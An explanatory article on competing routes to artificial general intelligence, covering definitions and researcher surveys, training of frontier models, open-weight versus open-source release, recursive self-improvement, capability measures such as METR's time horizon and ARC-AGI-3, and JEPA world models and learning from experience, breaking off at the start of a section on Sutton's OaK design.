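# Routes to artificial general intelligence, open-source development and the debate over recursive self-improvement

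## The terms: general AI, open models and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build AGI, and people who expect somebody to succeed disagree about how. Some expect it to come from larger and better-trained versions of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others think it needs a different design. They also disagree about whether the decisive work will happen in closed laboratories or in public, and about what will follow once AI systems do AI research. One possibility is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further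 improvements. The strength of that process would directly affect the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

### What counts as general intelligence

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book; neither the coinage nor the book settled what would count as AGI. Legg did not know that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework treats intelligence as a continuum and, instead of setting a single threshold, marks stages by how capable a system is and how wide a range of work it covers.

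Proposals for a single AGI threshold differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten cognitive abilities, taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests, each worth 10% of the total score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet one definition but not the other. For example, a model that forgets everything between conversations would lose marks for long-term memory under the first definition, but it might still do most paid desk work if the software around it saved good notes.

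The choice of term can change a forecast a lot, judging by the surveys that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run among AI researchers since 2016. It asks some participants when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

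An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey questions are about machines that people *could* build, whether or not anyone deploys them. Perhaps respondents picture surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation", but an abstract list of chores when they read "task".

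The gap persisted in the next round, from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the dates were 2042 and 2098, and the researchers could not clearly explain the difference. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time. Still, only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Both questions also set a higher bar than the opening paragraph's definition of AGI, since "every task" covers much more than "most intellectual work".

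A looser definition gives an earlier date, even one in the past. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% said such AI already exists. The sample is small, but the result shows why a date for "AGI" is nearly useless without a definition.

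### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model outputs gibberish.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers gather an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token. Researchers call the remaining error the pretraining loss.

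The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Automatic tests can grade a programming task, but a person or another model has to judge an essay, and those judgements are a much less reliable basis for training.

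Developers can also use more computation after training, when the model answers questions. The model's weights stay the same, but it writes out long intermediate working before it answers, or makes many attempts from which a checker picks the best. This improves the answers, but the extra computation has to be repeated for every question. A model usually runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. With a scaffold, a model can edit files and run experiments as well as chat.

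Earlier models already help make later ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites public evidence that AI systems generate and filter pretraining data, supply the scores in reinforcement learning and write most of the research code at the leading companies.

Progress from one generation of AI models to the next comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. The usual measure of the methods is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

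Gains from the two sources of progress multiply. If a developer uses four times as much training computation as last year, and algorithms have become three times as efficient, the new model will be about as good as one trained with twelve times last year's computation and last year's methods. Those numbers are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year since 2010, and an estimate of three times a year for pretraining algorithms. At those rates, hardware and spending account for a little over half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one. But estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, and at 10 the algorithms account for more than half.

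The uncertainty is hard to remove because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it from the gain in capability that extra computation does not explain, so the estimate can also include the effect of better training data. Finding better algorithms also means testing ideas, which requires experimental compute, the computing power used for trial runs rather than for the final training run or for serving users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

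### Open weights, open source and open development

Once the weights exist, the developer decides who gets them. It can keep them on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else secret. Anyone with a copy can run it without asking, train it further on private data or train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But they cannot tell from the weights alone which texts went into the training, how engineers filtered them, or which ideas failed during development.

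An open-source model comes with its weights and the code and data information needed to study, rebuild and change it. One example is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights, which makes open-source models sound more common than they are. Even with the code and data information, rebuilding a large model takes a great many chips.

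Open development by a community concerns who does the work and makes the decisions, and either kind of release can happen without it. A company can build a model privately and publish everything when it is finished. Volunteers can also build one in public from the start, as more than a thousand researchers did with the language model BLOOM in 2022, though they trained it on a French public supercomputer. So "open AI will catch up" may be a claim about companies that give weights away or about groups that can train a strong model without a company behind them, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

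### Four things that people call self-improvement

The terms for self-improvement are used even more loosely. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey study from Anthropic, uses RSI for future models that can build their own successors. The Cybernews survey described a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. According to Playtech, 26% of respondents said that such a system already exists. Slightly fewer said the same of AGI.

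Economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR address the confusion by separating four ideas.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have one. For example, engineers design computer chips on computers, and few people find this alarming. AI has had such loops for a long time, but we can't infer their strength from their existence.

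Research is *automatable* when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A system that matched a good researcher but cost a hundred times as much would not qualify. People may continue to do automatable research for a while because of regulation or slow adoption.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. Both have been growing very fast, so rapid progress in 2026 does not by itself show that AI has reached this condition. Steady exponential growth would not qualify either. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year on a fixed stock of chips, progress would be extremely fast but not accelerating in this sense. For that, efficiency would have to triple one year, quadruple the next and quintuple the year after. Automating all of the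 research does not guarantee such acceleration, although I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would certainly follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or a shortage of chips for experiments may limit even a million AI researchers.

The last idea is a *finite-time singularity*, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Suppose that capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months. Some growth equations behave this way, although no real quantity does. In practice, they predict very fast progress until something that the equation leaves out slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, but other writers use it for any very rapid rise. A "software intelligence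 explosion" means very rapid progress from better algorithms alone on a fixed stock of chips, and does not require capability to become infinite.

Much of the confused argument comes from treating evidence for one of these ideas as evidence for another. If AI writes most of a company's code, that is evidence of a feedback loop, and perhaps that research is becoming automatable, but it doesn't establish whether progress would keep accelerating on fixed inputs. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger.

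### Two measuring rods: time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

To see whether AI progress is speeding up, one needs a scale for capability, and the debate mostly relies on two.

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The model may need only a few minutes for those tasks. Its horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%.

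The tasks have to be self-contained and easy to score, which leaves out much of what makes a real job hard, such as vague goals and working with other people. Very long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so the measure is less reliable for the strongest models. A horizon also depends on the set of tasks as much as on the model. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. Models from mid-2024 succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure had passed 70%. Unless success rises with task length, the 2024 models had a 50% horizon of more than an hour and a half on these tasks, much longer than models of that date had on METR's software tasks.

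The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores at either extreme don't show which model is more capable. Epoch uses a statistical method to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Examiners use similar methods to compare candidates who sat different exams.

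The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and these are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much more research a laboratory gets done for each extra point, although this is the number they most need for their calculation. A single score also hides uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly in the narrow skills that improve algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while broader abilities lag. Both scales lean towards work that is easy to check, so scores could surge with little effect on the rest of the economy.

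### What the loop needs and who can run it

The technical route to AGI determines which inputs a self-improvement loop would need. If AGI comes from scaling up language models, the loop needs chips for experiments and training, and probably a great deal of data. If it comes from a design that learns from far less data, the scarce input might be one good idea, which would take few resources to use once somebody has had it. A system that has to learn by acting in the physical world would need time, since a robot cannot practise much faster than real time.

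Openness affects who can run the self-improvement loop. While the weights of the best models stay secret, only a few companies can use the AI systems that are best at AI research. Publishing the weights lets anyone with enough hardware run the same systems, and publishing the methods lets others build the next ones. How many new participants this adds also depends on the route to general AI. If chips are the scarce input, only groups that already own a data centre can join, whereas a design that runs on modest hardware could spread to thousands of groups within weeks of publication.

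## Scaling up language models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build their strongest systems in much the same way. They train a large language model, then build a bigger one with more text and further training. People who favour another design usually justify it by pointing to what they think large language models lack.

### The loss formula

As a developer adds parameters and training text, the pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, and experiments on small models predict fairly well where a much larger one will end up. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind study that fitted a formula to more than 400 models:

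L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

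Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. α and β are nearly equal, so a developer with more computation should increase N and D at the same rate. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. The DeepMind team therefore predicted that a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, trained on four times as much text, would perform better for the same amount of computation. They trained this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10²³ operations), and it outperformed Gopher.

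The formula also shows how quickly the returns diminish. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an α of about 0.35. With ten times as much computation, a developer can roughly triple both N and D, which shrinks each penalty by about a third. Halving the penalties takes about fifty times as much computation. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours agentic systems over a single large model, calls this an inevitable bottleneck. But extra computation and better algorithms have together been equivalent to about a twelvefold increase in computation each year, and at that rate the equivalent of a fiftyfold increase takes a little over a year and a half.

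A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts a model's loss, not which tasks it will be able to do. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, and larger models do worse on a few tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until about 2024, "scaling" mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, rewards the model for correct answers, regardless of the method it uses. A model that tries an approach, checks it and starts again is right more often than one that answers immediately, so this training makes the model more likely to work through problems at length. Developers also need only a way to check each answer, rather than a human-written solution to every problem.

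OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind. Since then developers have been able to scale reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning the model does for each question, as well as pretraining. There is no formula for scaling reinforcement learning or reasoning as well tested as Chinchilla's for pretraining.

The change in recipe affects how to read older judgments about scaling. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in 2025 that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. He may have been right about pretraining alone, but the results of 2026 show that language models kept improving.

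### The case that this route is enough

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a strong interest in AI, argues that the main drivers of progress, more computing power and more people working on algorithms, seem set to continue until at least 2028. If recent benchmark trends also continue, AI systems would surpass people at coding and scientific reasoning and complete projects of several months on their own. The article adds that new drivers have appeared every couple of years, as reasoning did in 2024. Whether or not such systems count as AGI, they might be good enough to do AI research, and so could help to find whatever is still missing.

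The weakest step in the argument is from benchmarks to months-long projects, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that are easy to score. The last step depends on how strong the self-improvement loop is. Still, the argument does not require today's language models to be the final design, a point many critics of "scaling" overlook.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes evolutions of the current approach, which large research communities are already working on with frontier-scale models, from paradigm shifts such as a completely new architecture. According to the paper, human-level AGI will probably need some of the evolutions, and true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). The paper is consistent with his statement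 taken literally, but the two differ on how much is needed beyond scaling.

AGI may not be far off even if it requires another major discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. If the next discovery is about as big as the last few, it could arrive within years. However, recent steps look like landmarks partly because they are recent, and it isn't obvious that chatbot training is as important as the invention of the neural network.

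### What researchers said when asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The question's wording is easy to misreport. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgement on large language models, but "current AI approaches" covers everything in use. The question is also only about scaling those approaches up, so someone who expected success from a larger language model plus two or three new ideas could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

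The 76% may also represent far fewer people than the 475 participants cited in news reports, because AAAI (2025) let participants choose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the theme on robots and other embodied systems, for example. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, according to The Decoder, and few academics have worked on a frontier model. Reasoning models were also only a few months old at the time.

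No later survey of similar standing seems to have repeated the question. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 when AGI would come, but the post doesn't report views on whether scaling would be enough. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Such a late date suggests that many of the experts expect obstacles, though these could be cost or the many unusual occupations as much as a flaw in language models.

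### ARC-AGI-3

What models have done since early 2025 is better evidence on this question than opinions from that time. The most striking change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a non-profit whose co-founder François Chollet favours a different route to AGI. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan a way to win.

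ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle-solving ability. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, not just on how many games it solves. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

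When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same kind of test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness (the scaffold around a model).

The first result comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model sees the game and decides which notes to carry forward. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, the harness condenses it instead of cutting off the oldest part.

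OpenAI had complained about this difference before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, explains that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and turned on the condensing, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

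This matters for three reasons. The simplest is that scores can be compared over time only if the harness stays the same. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the lower score came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is with 62.7%, which still means a rise of 37.2 percentage points in six months.

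The gap also shows that some of the early failure had little to do with reasoning, and that memory mattered more than extra reasoning on these games. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best score with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

The two scores measure different things. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions, because they supply all the necessary information and leave the model to select what is worth writing down. That is reasonable to test. But the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how they played, and it is certainly closer to how customers use the model.

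ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. The scores also don't show how much training on similar games may have helped Astra, and anyone can practise on the 25 public games.

### Which objections remain

Objections to the dominant method predate ChatGPT. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected objections about performance, leaving out those about inner features such as consciousness. Several of today's objections are easier to test than the ones collected in 2019.

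Language models need far more examples than people do. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would take about 24,000 years to read Chinchilla's training text. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) repeats one explanation, that the brain forms compact abstractions while a language model mostly stores a vast collection of special cases. If so, models should cope badly with anything new, but Astra's results are strong evidence against that prediction. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. It also invented a shorthand for its notes on the objects, the rules and the next several moves, which looks a good deal like abstraction. Training still takes a huge amount of text, but the claim that language models can't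 learn an unfamiliar task quickly is out of date, at least for small and orderly tasks.

Learning is still expensive for these models. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, enough to pay human testers for about 2,000 attempts at a game.

The objection that language models lack lasting learning has held up better. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so when Astra finishes a game, whatever it worked out is lost unless the scaffold saves it. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a good scaffold can make up for this within one game, but not that it can do so over a year in a job, where much of what an experienced worker knows never gets written down. Developers release new models every few months, but retraining a model for everybody is a slow way to teach it what one customer's office has learned.

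Language models have become more reliable, but they still make many errors. TechFinitive reports that 60% of the AAAI respondents doubted that problems such as inaccuracy would be solved soon. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any model on METR's tasks was about an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for the end of the year. At that length, the model still fails one task in five, a rate few employers would accept from a person. If failures came at a constant rate during a task, the same model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes. The real curve will differ, but the tasks that models can complete with high reliability are clearly much shorter than the headline figures.

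Recent results have done least to test the objection about the physical world. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system cannot learn how to act by passively taking in text or video, and that text leaves out knowledge everybody takes for granted. Systems that act can form a theory of cause and effect, test it and revise it. Astra did something like this without a body. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote programs to navigate a maze, handle combat and predict where the guards would go, and another to check its predictions against what happened. So the ability to act may matter more than having a body, and the chapter concedes that embodiment is not strictly necessary for learning causes. But the maze was a grid of coloured squares, so the trial did not test whether Astra could learn how physical objects slip, bend or break.

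How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, and a system could do most intellectual work while being very bad at manual tasks. But LeCun and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton think a system must learn from the world, and not mainly from what people have written about it, to become generally intelligent.

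## World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver want to keep neural networks but change what the networks learn. LeCun, formerly of Meta, wants them to learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from video. Sutton and his former student Silver want them to learn from the consequences of their own actions and to keep learning for as long as they run. Each has founded a company to pursue his idea.

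### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

A world model is a system that predicts what will happen next, often given a particular action. The obvious way to train one on video is to have it predict every pixel of the next frame, but much of a frame is unpredictable and unimportant. When a ball rolls past a tree, for example, the model can predict the ball's path but not the flutter of each leaf, and the leaves may fill far more of the picture.

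LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network called the encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its encoding. A second network, the predictor, takes the current encoding and an action and predicts the encoding of the next observation. The system never has to redraw the picture, so the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the ball. In slightly simplified notation, the training objective in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, is:

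L = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the real one. On its own, this term can be minimised by giving every observation the same encoding, which makes every prediction perfect but the model useless. The second term, R, penalises this failure, known as collapse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One version of R measures how far the encodings depart from a bell-shaped distribution, so identical encodings receive a large penalty.

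Planning uses the same two networks. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted result has an encoding close to the goal's. In V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun and others built at Meta, the cost of a sequence of T actions is:

C(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

z is the encoding of the current camera image, s is the position of the robot's hand, and z_goal is the encoding of the goal picture. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted encoding and the goal's.

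Suppose a robot arm has to grasp a cup, and the goal picture shows the cup in its gripper. The program first draws 800 random movements, each described by seven numbers for the change in the hand's position, angle and grip. The predictor computes an encoding for the outcome of each movement, and the program ranks the movements by how closely these encodings match that of the goal picture. It then draws 800 more, clustered around the best ones, and continues for ten rounds. The arm makes the movement the search settled on, which is at most about 13 centimetres long. Then the camera takes a new picture and the procedure starts again. To plan several movements ahead, the program feeds each predicted encoding back into the predictor.

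### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They hid patches of each clip, and the network learned to predict their encodings. To prevent collapse, they took the target encodings from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the first one's, rather than adding a penalty. Training never adjusted this copy directly to make the targets easier to predict.

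In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The videos included failed attempts, and the training used no labels identifying the task or which attempts succeeded.

The researchers then tested the result, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an open robot model that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, after giving Octo further training on the same collection of robot videos. Each model had ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. These are the average success rates:

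| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo on most of the tasks that involved objects, after training on very little robot data. Each success rate is rough, though, because it comes from only 20 attempts. The model succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which is probably partly due to chance, since the longer task includes a grasp. Octo dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show how V-JEPA 2-AC would compare with the robot systems of 2026.

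The most direct evidence for predicting encodings is a second comparison, with the video-generation model Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC chose each movement in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidates. An attempt to pick up and place an object takes 18 movements, which means about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos, which never completed the task. However, Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and a team with more practice might get better results.

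The researchers also gave the robot help that the success rates don't show. To move a cup, the arm must first reach it, but doing so barely makes the scene look more like the final picture, so a search that considers only the next movement would not favor it. The researchers therefore supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and fixed in advance when the program would switch between them. Planning further ahead would reduce the need for such help, but prediction errors accumulate, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

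### AMI Labs and later work on JEPA

LeCun launched AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat, who had also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building. He gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

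The company's scientific record is hard to separate from LeCun's academic work. A guide to AMI Labs from the French Tech Journal features LeWorldModel, a small JEPA system from March 2026, but the paper lists LeCun under New York University and none of its authors under AMI Labs. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) made training much simpler. Earlier systems needed several penalty terms, a ready-made encoder or a slow-moving copy to prevent collapse. LeWorldModel uses only the two terms in the formula above, with one setting to tune where the closest earlier method had six. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and is competitive with them on a range of control tasks. This is good evidence that collapse is manageable, but it doesn't show what a much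 larger model of this kind could do.

Other work addresses V-JEPA 2's limits. The French Tech Journal also describes a system that stacks two world models with different time-scales on one encoder. The slower model could set intermediate goals for the faster one, whereas people set those goals for V-JEPA 2.

Another weakness is that the original predictor gives only one outcome. If a car might turn left or right, a single prediction may land between the two and describe neither. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, mentions a version that represents several possible futures, but researchers have tried it only in toy experiments.

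Some researchers still want world models to produce images. In November 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, an open-source world model that also predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the result back into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), people can check these predictions against what really happens. With a pure JEPA system, it is harder to notice when the encoder has dropped something important.

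None of these results compares JEPA with language models on language models' own tasks. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in September 2026 LeCun presented JEPA as a more complete route than language models to AI that understands the world. To support that claim, a JEPA system would have to plan over hours instead of seconds and pursue goals that can't be shown in a photograph. It would also have to apply its understanding of the physical world to intellectual work. Otherwise, language models would still be closer to AGI as most people define it.

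JEPA's strongest result on tasks involving language came from combining it with a language model. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combined system got the best results for its size (8 billion parameters) on several video question-answering tests. A world model may therefore end up as a component of a language model.

### The argument from experience

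V-JEPA 2 stops learning when its training ends, as a language model does. Sutton thinks this is a basic mistake. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that imitation cannot supply knowledge that no human has yet. A system trained on text by experts from a thousand years ago might have reasoned about physics in religious terms, and more text from the same experts would not have corrected it, because the correction depended on people making hypotheses and running experiments.

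Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to agents that learn continuously over years instead of in short conversations. These agents would act through instruments and computers as well as dialogue, and plan with a world model that they keep correcting. Their rewards would come from measured results. For example, a system can discover a cake recipe that an expert would undervalue if somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, but not if the expert judges the recipe only by reading it.

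For a broader goal such as "improve my fitness", a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one reward, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. This makes rewards plentiful, but an agent that learns from its effect on somebody's health may wait months for each useful signal, whereas AlphaProof could check proofs as fast as its computers allowed.

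The paper explains why the field turned away from this approach. Reinforcement learning systems had mastered Go, chess and StarCraft in simulators with a single clear reward, but the method never extended to open-ended problems. Language models gained their breadth by training on human text, but Silver and Sutton think they gave up the ability to discover things for themselves.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

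Sutton's design for a continually learning agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. In an example from McGill University lecture slides (2024), a robot goes forward until it gets too close to an object. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about where its options lead.

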